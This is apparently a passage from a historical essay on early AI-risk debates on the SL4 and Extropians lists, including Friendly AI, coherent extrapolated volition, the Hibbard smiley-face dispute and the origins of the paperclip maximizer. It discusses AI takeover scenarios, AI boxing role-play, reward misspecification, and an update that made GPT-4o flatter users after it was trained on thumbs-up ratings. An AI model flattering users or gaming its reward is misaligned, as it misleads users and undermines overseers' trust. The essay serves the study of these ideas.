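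Yudkowsky thought a small team could not write a mind alone. In his plan, volunteers would first develop Aicore, an open-source AI architecture, much as programmers had developed Linux. A new programming language called Flare would help them. The first products would be modest tools for finding bugs and writing software. If these saved companies money, an industry would grow around Aicore and improve it for profit. His project could then use the improvements to build a seed AI and run the final program on rented supercomputers.

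Racing like this makes sense only if it reduces the danger from nanotechnology by more than it increases the danger from AI. The plan defined failure as an event that destroyed all intelligent life in the Solar System and so permanently prevented the Singularity. This definition left out much of the danger from AI, because an AI that destroyed humanity would itself survive, and the project would count as a success. Yudkowsky added, however, that most of his readers would want to share the Singularity with as many people as possible, and that billions of deaths would probably count as "at least a partial failure".

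In the plan, Yudkowsky treated governments mainly as obstacles. He wanted supporters to oppose AI regulation and evade any that passed, keep copies of their work in several countries, and be ready to move to Australia or, if necessary, China. If a country banned AI research altogether, the programmers could work in secret and use encryption to hide their identities. He had already abandoned the idea of running the final program across the internet, largely because it would attract public and government opposition. He thought it would be safest if few people outside technology circles heard about the Singularity, though he doubted that it could stay quiet for long.

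### The Singularity Institute

The plan called for a nonprofit organisation, which Yudkowsky founded on 27 July 2000 with Sabine Atkins (then Sabine Stoeckel) and Brian Atkins, who provided the starting money. Timelines gives the purpose stated on the organisation's tax form as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Charities file that form after the year it covers, so the word "Friendly" may have been added shortly after the founding. The institute intended to build the AI itself, and kept that purpose on its form until 2006.

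Within weeks, Yudkowsky marked large parts of the plan as obsolete. A private research team would now design the seed AI, the institute no longer intended to use open source, and an AI industry might be unnecessary. He said he now understood seed AI better and thought it might take fewer resources. The institute kept Flare, formally launching its development in July 2001 and cancelling it in 2003.

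Also in 2000, by his later account, Yudkowsky began to think about giving an AI moral goals. In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalled noticing that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life was meaningless. Those people would have a reason to oppose his project and support one that respected their wish. Brian Atkins, who was paying for the work, was probably one of them. Yudkowsky felt that somebody who helped him out of altruism should not have cause to regret it. He started working out a fallback morality for a superintelligence that found no purpose of its own.

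Yudkowsky thus first took up Friendly AI to repair his argument for hastening the Singularity. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, Yudkowsky (2008) called it a "contingency plan" in case life was meaningless, which he had thought unlikely at the time. This fallback let him admit a 10%, and later a 20%, chance that his old view was wrong without giving up the project.

### Creating Friendly AI

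In June 2001, the institute published the result, a book-length document titled *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky 2001). Yudkowsky defined Friendly AI as producing actions that benefit humans and do not harm them, in systems able to make real-world plans. The design had to keep working if the AI became far more intelligent than its makers, and it could not depend on the AI staying stupid or believing something false. He also thought it prudent to assume that nobody could restrain the AI by force.

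Yudkowsky illustrated one part of the problem with an imaginary planet where people fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both parties want fewer accidents and disagree only about which side is safer. An AI that shares this goal can settle the question by looking at the facts, but an AI ordered to drive on the right would do so even if driving on the left saved lives.

The programmers might also describe the deeper goal badly. Yudkowsky's central idea was that the AI should treat its stated goals as uncertain approximations of what its programmers meant, and their corrections as evidence about the real goal. He called this "external reference semantics", because the real goal lies outside the AI's current description of it.

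Suppose a traffic AI considers two hypotheses. It gives 80% to the hypothesis that its programmers want as few accidents as possible, and 20% to the hypothesis that they want few accidents while people can still travel. It proposes closing all the roads, and a programmer objects. If this objection is ten times likelier under the travel hypothesis, Bayes' rule gives that hypothesis a new probability of

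(0.2 × 10) / (0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1) = 2 / 2.8 ≈ 71%.

A second, independent objection of the same strength raises it to about 96%. An AI that was certain it should minimise accidents would treat the programmer as an obstacle, but the uncertain AI has a reason to listen, because the correction helps it find out what it is trying to do.

The scheme could fail in several ways. Updating only moves probability between hypotheses that the AI already considers, so if the true goal is not among them, the AI will not find it however many corrections it receives. The AI also needs a good model of why programmers object. They may be mistaken, and an AI that learned how to influence them might cause the approval it was supposed to measure. Early overconfidence is also dangerous. If the AI gives the travel hypothesis a probability of only 0.01%, the same objection raises it to just 0.1%, and the AI may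 close the roads anyway. Corrections are also of little use against a bug in the code that interprets them.

Yudkowsky was fairly optimistic about such problems. He considered a sceptic's story in which an AI, told to solve the Riemann hypothesis, turns the Solar System into computers and kills everyone. He replied that everybody in the audience knows this is unfriendly, and that an AI that fully understood human judgement might therefore avoid it without any compromise in its design. But Bostrom's point from 1998 applies here, because an AI could understand that judgement and not care about it. Yudkowsky's design dealt with this by making the AI's goal whatever its programmers meant, so it would work only if they got that part right.

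Drexler praised the document for beginning to fill one of the "greatest remaining blank spots" in the picture of humanity's future. Its policy chapter changed less than its technical ones. Yudkowsky marked regulation and relinquishment (giving up a technology) with minus signs and selective support with a plus sign. He now believed that a badly designed AI could be a catastrophe, and concluded that his institute should build a well-designed one soon.

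### The break in 2002

Yudkowsky announced a draft paper on general intelligence to SL4 in April 2002. A reader named Emil Gilliam asked whether Yudkowsky's AI design stayed too close to the human mind. Yudkowsky answered that engineers could probably not build a completely alien mind, because they would not understand it while putting it together.

He later wrote that he gave up this view while working on a science fiction story. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky (2008) described a plot device that forced the future into a narrow range of outcomes without thinking. He noticed that human intelligence and natural selection also narrowed the range of outcomes, and began to call all three "optimization processes". Such a process needs no wisdom about which goals are worth having. An AI could combine an accurate model of the world with any way of scoring outcomes, and would steer the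 future towards whatever scored highest.

In 2001 Yudkowsky had recommended a design known to be Friendly over one that might be, as a precaution, but had not been sure that a superintelligence could fill the universe with paperclips. Now he was sure, and he reexamined his early design. In 1998 he had written that a superintelligence that became certain all goals were worthless would become inactive. He now concluded that his design would have turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run. This seems right, because a machine looking for the meaning of life can always use more computers and energy, and if there is no answer to find, it may never become certain enough to stop.

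A reader called Roko objected that some minds, including human ones, are not optimizers of this kind. Yudkowsky agreed about humans. His 1997 argument still fails, because it required every superintelligence to be moral, and one possible exception refutes it.

*The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, another of the 2008 posts, dates the realisation to late 2002. Yudkowsky decided he had to stop and say he was not ready to write the code. He still wanted to build an AI, and in April 2003 he told SL4 that the institute needed "extremely bright programmers". He hoped to attract them with a book about rationality.

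In a 2008 comment, Shane Legg, an AI researcher who co-founded DeepMind two years later, doubted that stopping was wise. He argued that someone who tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete AI design would probably miss important things and would take longer than whoever built the first powerful AI. Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, replied that Friendliness was not a separate module and that working on it was a way of working on AI. That answers Legg's first point better than his second. Yudkowsky had spent years arguing that somebody else would build powerful AI first, and he now thought that beating a rival was no use if the resulting AI killed everyone. Legg could accept this and still be right that a careful project would be slower than its rivals.

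### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Creating Friendly AI* had explained how an AI might learn what its programmers meant, but said much less about what they should intend. Yudkowsky summarized the goal as "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity", which he admitted would make sense to people but not to a young AI.

Yudkowsky (2004) revised this part of the theory in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. He proposed that the AI should work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be and had grown up further together. It should act where those wishes agree. In his simple example, a person chooses box A because they think it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who wanted to help would give them box B. Cases are harder when knowing more would change what people want as well as how they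 would get it.

This meant that the programmers no longer had to decide what was good, and that their own wishes would count no more than anyone else's. It also broke with "Staring into the Singularity". In 1996 Yudkowsky had wanted a machine to discover a purpose that would bind any mind. He still wanted a machine to find the answer for people, but the answer now depended on what human beings are like, so a species with different wishes would get a different one.

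The proposal left large questions open. People's wishes might still conflict after they had learned a great deal. The result could depend on whether the AI modeled them as better informed first or kinder first, and living people might reject the wishes the AI concluded they would have had. Yudkowsky knew why they might resent this. In *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), he wrote that his most painful memories were of other people acting on his behalf because they thought they knew better. He also expected the 2004 text to go out of date quickly. He joked that it should stay current until late June, when he planned to have "an unexpected insight", and then added that the insight had taken two days.

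### His recollections and his critics

Yudkowsky criticized his mistakes severely in the 2008 posts, but he wrote the posts from memory, said he could not bear to reread his old work, and was unsure of the order of events. One reader of *My Naturalistic Awakening* placed the change about a year earlier and recalled "intense relief" when *Creating Friendly AI* appeared.

Yudkowsky's later account also differs from his old messages in places. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action* he wrote that he had once thought any movement towards superintelligence "a pure good without a hint of danger". But in 1998 he had told the Extropians that it might bring a painful death for the entire human race, and had described to Bostrom the hells that badly chosen goals could create. He had not yet accepted that an AI built to seek the truth might kill everyone for no good purpose. The later post also lists dropping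 the open-source plan among the few changes he made after accepting that AI could be dangerous, but his note at the time gave a technical reason, that a small team might be enough.

In his five posts about his change of mind, Yudkowsky mentions his thoughts about Atkins, Gilliam's question and the unfinished story, but he does not credit Bostrom or any other critic from the Extropians list. He was trying to teach readers how to abandon a mistaken belief, so he may have left people out. But the messages of 1998 suggest that argument on the list did little to change his mind at the time. Bostrom told him then that knowing what is good does not make a mind want it, which is most of what Yudkowsky worked out for himself in 2002. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, he explained that he had been good at refuting other people but had not applied the same standard to his own position.

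The lists did affect the work in a smaller way. *Creating Friendly AI* ends by answering questions Yudkowsky had often heard on mailing lists, and he circulated several drafts before the final version. He may also have kept thinking about Bostrom's objection for longer than he remembered. By his own account, though, he made progress once he had to work out in technical detail how to put a morality into an AI, which he started doing because of a worry about his funder.

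## What SL4 debated and what the lists passed on

Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, thought *Creating Friendly AI* was wrong about both machines and politics. He argued with Yudkowsky about it on SL4 in 2003. They argued again in 2006, after Yudkowsky used Hibbard's proposal as an example of how a well-meant design could destroy humanity.

### Rewarding machines for human happiness

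Hibbard had published the proposal in a 2001 journal article, which Yudkowsky later quoted at length. Hibbard hoped to give machines "unconditional love for all humans". Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Designers would then build the finished recogniser into more powerful machines, where it would give positive reward when people were happy and negative reward when they were not. This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and learns to choose those that bring more reward.

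In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), Hibbard first objected that the Singularity Institute neglected politics. He argued that companies and governments would own the largest machines and give them goals such as profit or military power, and that only a public movement and a regulator could force these owners to do otherwise. He also objected that the institute's guidelines relied on words such as "valid" and "good" without defining them, so a rich organisation could interpret them however it liked.

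Yudkowsky replied the next day, admitting that his theory was incomplete but rejecting the politics. He wrote that few people wanted to destroy the world and that the danger was someone doing it by accident. In his view, people who fought over an AI's values were "simply fighting over who gets to commit suicide", because nobody who wanted something so petty would understand enough to make the AI obey. He also doubted that officials could tell whether a design was safe by inspecting it.

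His point about accidents was strong, but he had no good reason to think that anyone able to build a controllable AI would also be decent. A few months earlier he had given up the idea that intelligence makes a machine moral, but he was now assuming something similar about the people who would build one.

### Hard and soft takeoff

Goertzel thought the two sides disagreed mainly about speed. In a message that Hibbard answered on 26 May, Goertzel distinguished people who expected a hard takeoff from those who expected a soft one, in which regulation and peer review would have time to work. He expected a "semi-hard takeoff", which he did not find very reassuring.

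Hibbard accepted the diagnosis. He expected years or decades to pass between the first intelligent machines and the Singularity, partly because a mind needs experience as well as computing power. He thought frightened voters would demand action during that time. Secret projects would have to hide their computers and staff, while a government could pay for something on the scale of the Manhattan Project. He admitted that a country without regulation was a "disturbing problem".

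Yudkowsky and Hibbard disagreed about more than speed. On 29 May Yudkowsky argued that Hibbard's recogniser would respond just as positively to "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" as to happy people. The AI would seem to work until it could replace humans or calculated that it could win a fight with them. A slow takeoff helps only if such a fault becomes apparent while people can still correct it.

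Hibbard answered that an intelligent mind would build a model of the world that linked happiness to family, freedom, friends and meaningful work. A baby starts with simple responses to warmth and milk and comes to love its mother in a much richer way. Hibbard wrote that he valued the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, but never thought of replacing her with "a doll and a tape recording". His answer explains how a machine might learn what people care about, but not why it would care about the same things if its reward still came from the recogniser.

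The argument about takeoff continued in December 2004, when an SL4 member, Justin Corwin, tried to estimate the economic value of AI for investors. Yudkowsky complained that Corwin had left out recursive self-improvement, which might eliminate the profitable years. He also accused people of counting the same doubt repeatedly. If there is a 90% chance that AI will be powerful enough to remake the Solar System, and three consequences certainly follow if it is, then the chance of all three is 90%. Someone who applies the doubt again to each consequence gets 0.9³, or about 73%.

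Goertzel remained unconvinced. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea* (2010), he complained that he could find no clear argument for the institute's view that an AI without a provably safe design would probably end humanity. He reconstructed one himself from the premises that most possible minds would not suit human values, that a hard takeoff was fairly likely, and that people would have little hope of stopping it. He thought the conclusion made sense given those premises, but he did not accept them.

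### The smiley faces of 2006

In 2006 Yudkowsky circulated a draft chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book Bostrom was editing. In it he quoted Hibbard's 2001 article and asked whether a superintelligence built as the article proposed would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces.

Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called this contradictory because Yudkowsky had imagined an AI clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a human face. Hibbard also complained that the chapter compared his idea with a primitive neural network from a story that is probably apocryphal. In the story, an army network was meant to detect tanks but learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones instead.

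Yudkowsky replied on 6 June that a larger network trained on the same pictures would have made the same mistake. While Hibbard's AI was young, it would be unable to make molecular smileys, so nobody would correct it for counting them as smiles. By the time it could make them, it would be too powerful to correct, and a vast number of smileys would outweigh people's "frantic frowns".

He then gave an example, which Hibbard quoted in his answer of 15 June. The AI learns from three human smiles, marked "plus", and twelve dogs, cats, boats and cars, marked "minus". It later encounters eighteen new things, including two human smiles and three smileys. One rule marks only the human smiles "plus" and another marks the smileys too, yet both rules fit all fifteen training examples.

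The examples alone allow 2¹⁸, or 262,144, ways of sorting the eighteen new things. The way the AI sorts them depends on how it generalises, which its designers may not know. Yudkowsky agreed that a superintelligence could easily tell a smile from a smiley, but it could still put both on the "plus" side.

Hibbard answered that Yudkowsky was "not demonstrating a general problem", only choosing examples that failed for trivial reasons. He described reinforcement learning as a way of stating a problem that many algorithms might solve, including some not yet invented. He argued that people agree very widely about what a human is, and that an AI rewarded for agreeing with them would learn to classify things as they do. He had also already changed his design, proposing in a 2004 paper that the AI should keep learning to recognise people and their happiness, with human agreement as the reward.

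Yudkowsky thought this moved the problem without solving it, since the AI might count tiny speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" as human agreement.

Hibbard was right that a possible failure is not necessarily a likely one. Children learn words from a few examples and then mostly agree about new cases, so some learners do generalise as people want. But he kept defending the AI's ability to recognise humans, while Yudkowsky was asking what would earn the AI reward. By 2014, Hibbard had come much closer to Yudkowsky's worry. In his book *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, published that year, he proposed several measures to stop an AI from corrupting the source of its reward, and wrote that experience suggested simple designs would not work.

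Yudkowsky returned to the quarrel in *Magical Categories*, and others have taken it up. Richard Loosemore, in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, thought most lay people would side with Hibbard. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) repeats the objection that an AI that reduced happiness to a count of smileys would hardly be intelligent.

Experience with learned rewards since 2025 gives Yudkowsky's general point some support. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users too much, and it traced part of the fault to a new reward based on their thumbs-up ratings. The ratings had been a reasonable stand-in for helpfulness until the model was trained hard to maximize them. But users noticed within days and the company withdrew the update, as Hibbard would have expected in a soft takeoff. The same year, the leading reinforcement learning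 researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton suggested that they knew in outline how to make powerful AIs care about human welfare. Steven Byrnes, in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agreed with them about where AI was heading but strongly disputed that claim. Byrnes offered no experimental evidence, and nobody has tested either view on a superintelligence.

### Would an AI keep its goals?

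Even a correctly specified goal might not last in a machine that rewrites itself. On 3 May 2002 Dai opened an SL4 thread called "supergoal stability". A supergoal is the goal from which an AI derives all its others. Yudkowsky had argued in *Creating Friendly AI* that an AI would judge changes to itself by the goals it already had, and so would reject any change that worked against them.

In Dai's thread, Yudkowsky soon replied to Goertzel, who doubted that anyone could predict from first principles whether an AI would keep its goals. Goertzel compared the question to the stability of the weather, which people had argued about on intuition until Edward Lorenz's work on chaos became well known. He argued that an AI might want to keep its goals and still lose them as small errors built up. By December 2004 Yudkowsky had adopted a strict rule that would meet this objection. He would use only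 algorithms whose workings he understood, and would avoid any self-modification that was merely likely to be safe. He said this was what made Friendly AI harder than AI.

SL4 members also discussed whether people could keep an AI locked up, and in 2002 some of them role-played the situation, with one person as the AI and another as its keeper.

Dai (2008), in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, gave a different reason to doubt that AIs would stay as their designers made them. In his example, one AI wants at least 60% of the universe turned into paperclips and another wants 60% turned into staples. Either might lose a war, so they consider building a joint successor that values the two goals equally. If the successor had a 90% chance of succeeding with paperclips and an 88% chance with staples, it would choose paperclips every time, because tossing a coin between the goals would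 succeed only 89% of the time. The staple AI would therefore refuse to merge. Both AIs might accept a successor that tossed the coin, but standard decision theory never ranks a coin toss above its best outcome.

They could toss the coin first and then build an ordinary maximiser for the winner, although the loser would have good reason to back out. Dai's second example has no such remedy. Two AIs may each spend 2 units of value on one guess at the combination of a safe whose contents are worth 3. Each AI is 90% confident of a different combination. Acting separately, each expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 from its guess, so it tries it. A successor that averaged their beliefs would expect only 0.45 × 3 = 1.35 from either guess and would try neither. The two AIs would foresee this and not merge. Dai concluded that the usual definition of rationality suited individuals but might not suit an AI that represented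 a group.

### From the lists to institutions

Dai's later work is among the best documented to come out of the lists. The *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* lists threads he started on the Extropians list from 1997, on SL4 from 2002 to 2008, and on LessWrong from April 2009. That August on LessWrong, he introduced what became updateless decision theory, a subject that people at the Singularity Institute also worked on there.

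The institute sent its newsletter, *The SIAI Voice* (2004), to SL4, and Yudkowsky put his theory of collective volition on the list's wiki. In a notice that the Foresight Institute reprinted, he joked that unless he heard objections before the Singularity, he would assume the whole human species was "okay with this". Hibbard (2005) objected to the theory in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, though he thought it clearer than the earlier guidelines. The institute later drew people from LessWrong. According to the *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis*, fifteen of the site's users spent a summer working together in a house in Santa Clara under the institute's auspices.

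Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who became a major funder of work on AI risk, told the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011) that the institute was the first group to bring the problem to his attention. This is first-hand evidence of the institute's influence, but it connects Tallinn to the lists only indirectly.

Messages also connect the Extropians list to Bostrom's academic work. In the spring of 1999, he and Dai argued there about the doomsday argument, the claim that humanity will probably end sooner than people think. Suppose either 200 billion or 200 trillion people will ever live. If you are roughly the hundred-billionth person and treat yourself as a random member of the human race, your position is a thousand times more likely under the smaller total. Under the "self-indication" principle, your existence is itself evidence for a larger population. Here it favours the larger total by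 a factor of a thousand, so the two effects cancel exactly. Bostrom thought this cancellation was the main reason to adopt the principle, but he saw big problems with the principle.

Bostrom published a book about such reasoning, *Anthropic Bias*, in 2002. So the list was certainly one place where he tried out the subject, and its members plausibly improved his arguments. Yudkowsky's later influence on him is better documented, because Bostrom cited two of Yudkowsky's works in a 2003 paper on the ethics of advanced AI. Hanson, who had argued against Bostrom in 1996, became a research associate of the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom founded at Oxford.

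The connection with DeepMind is weaker. In *The AI Doomers* (2025), an episode of the podcast The Last Invention, speakers recall Shane Legg as a member of the Extropians list, along with the usual famous names. Better evidence shows only that Legg followed the wider argument. Hibbard cited a paper by Legg and Marcus Hutter against Yudkowsky in 2006, and Legg criticised Yudkowsky's strategy on Overcoming Bias in 2008. DeepMind's founders also say they met Peter Thiel, an early investor in the company and a backer of the Singularity Institute, through the institute's 2010 conference. The lists may have shaped Legg's interest in dangerous AI, but this is only plausible. DeepMind became famous for reinforcement learning, the general approach that Hibbard had defended against Yudkowsky.

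### Where the paperclips came from

The paperclip maximizer is an imaginary superintelligence that turns everything within reach into paperclips. People usually associate it with Bostrom, who described it in a 2003 paper. He presented the paper at a conference in Germany that began on 28 July and put it online within about a week.

But on 11 March 2003 Yudkowsky had already written to the Extropians about an AI "devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". This is the earliest known public mention. It does not settle who thought of the example first, because Bostrom must have written his paper some time before the conference, and the two men could have discussed the example privately. Yudkowsky believes he sent an earlier message, and in 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find it. No one is known to have collected the money. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) reports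 that both Sandberg and Yudkowsky said at a debate in January 2026 that they might have originated the example.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky have also disagreed about what the paperclip maximizer means. In Bostrom's version, well-meaning programmers could mistakenly give the AI the wrong goal. Yudkowsky has since said that he meant an AI whose training left it with a strange goal nobody had chosen, which happened to be best satisfied by molecules shaped like paperclips. The edit history of LessWrong's *paperclip maximizer* page shows that an earlier version traced the idea to conversations between Yudkowsky and Bostrom, and a later one traced it to Yudkowsky's message on the Extropians list.

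The general idea is older than the paperclips, since Bostrom had made the same point with park benches in 1998.

### Critics of the lists and their legacy

Hibbard accused the institute's supporters of contempt for democracy, citing a message in which Samantha Atkins wrote that most Americans believed in demons and barely understood simple algebra, and another in which Yudkowsky wrote that democracy had "known bugs". The charge fits Atkins's message well. Yudkowsky was making a narrower claim, that Congress did not understand how little it knew, but he offered no other way for the public to have a say. In *superlative summary* (2007), a critical blog discussion, one contributor blamed science fiction and Ayn Rand's philosophy for distorting this kind of talk about AI, and quoted the AI entrepreneur Peter Voss, who said that Rand had inspired crucial parts of his theory of intelligence. Voss's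 remark shows that Rand influenced one person's work, but not that the arguments about AI risk depend on her philosophy.

In 1996, during a discussion about offensive bluntness on the Extropians list, Bostrom wrote that black people were less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. He published the message in January 2023, after hearing that someone was searching the archive, and apologised. He called it disgusting and said it did not represent his views then or now. Critics objected that he still left open whether genes explain differences between groups, a question he said was outside his expertise. Oxford investigated and told him that it considered the apology sincere and did not think he held racist views.

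Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, made a much broader accusation in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). The acronym stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres argue that these ideologies form a single bundle that descends from twentieth-century eugenics and drives the race to build general AI. In 2023, James Hughes, a left-wing transhumanist, and Eli Sennesh had called an earlier form of the argument a conspiracy theory that ignored the political differences among transhumanists.

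The bundle claim is right that the groups overlapped. Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Hanson and Dai all took part in several of them, and many Extropians hoped to redesign human beings. But this overlap does not prove that the groups had a common programme, and their members were often bitterly divided.

The January 2026 debate reunited Yudkowsky with More, Sandberg and Natasha Vita-More, an artist and transhumanist married to More. The Mindplex summary of it is by a self-described member of the pro-AI camp. More stressed the danger of not building general AI, because ageing would otherwise kill everyone alive. Other participants favoured several layers of imperfect safeguards. Yudkowsky said that any superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone, and he now regarded Friendly AI as a failed project. He wanted a treaty under which the United States and China would be ready to bomb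 data centres in countries that broke it. His position had changed more than anyone else's in the debate, since in 2000 he had advised supporters to evade AI regulation. Vita-More told the others that they were good people who had known each other for decades but were "not aligned".

Gebru and Torres could reply that the two sides disagree about the danger but want the same future. There is some evidence for this, since Nate Soares, who wrote a book with Yudkowsky calling for a halt to superintelligence, told The Last Invention that he was still a techno-optimist about most other things. But More and Yudkowsky would give opposite advice to a company or government deciding whether to build a superintelligence. Anyone who treats Extropian ideas as one cause of the AI race also has to explain why one of the best-known people from the list is trying to stop it.

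Adam Becker, a science journalist with a doctorate in astrophysics, argues in *More Everything Forever* (2025) that the technology industry's hopes of immortality, space empires and superintelligence rest on poor science and distract from present problems. Much of what the Extropians expected, such as Clemmensen's plan to finish nanotechnology within weeks, deserves this criticism. Their interest in AI that speeds up AI research is harder to dismiss, because METR measured such a speedup at Anthropic in 2026.
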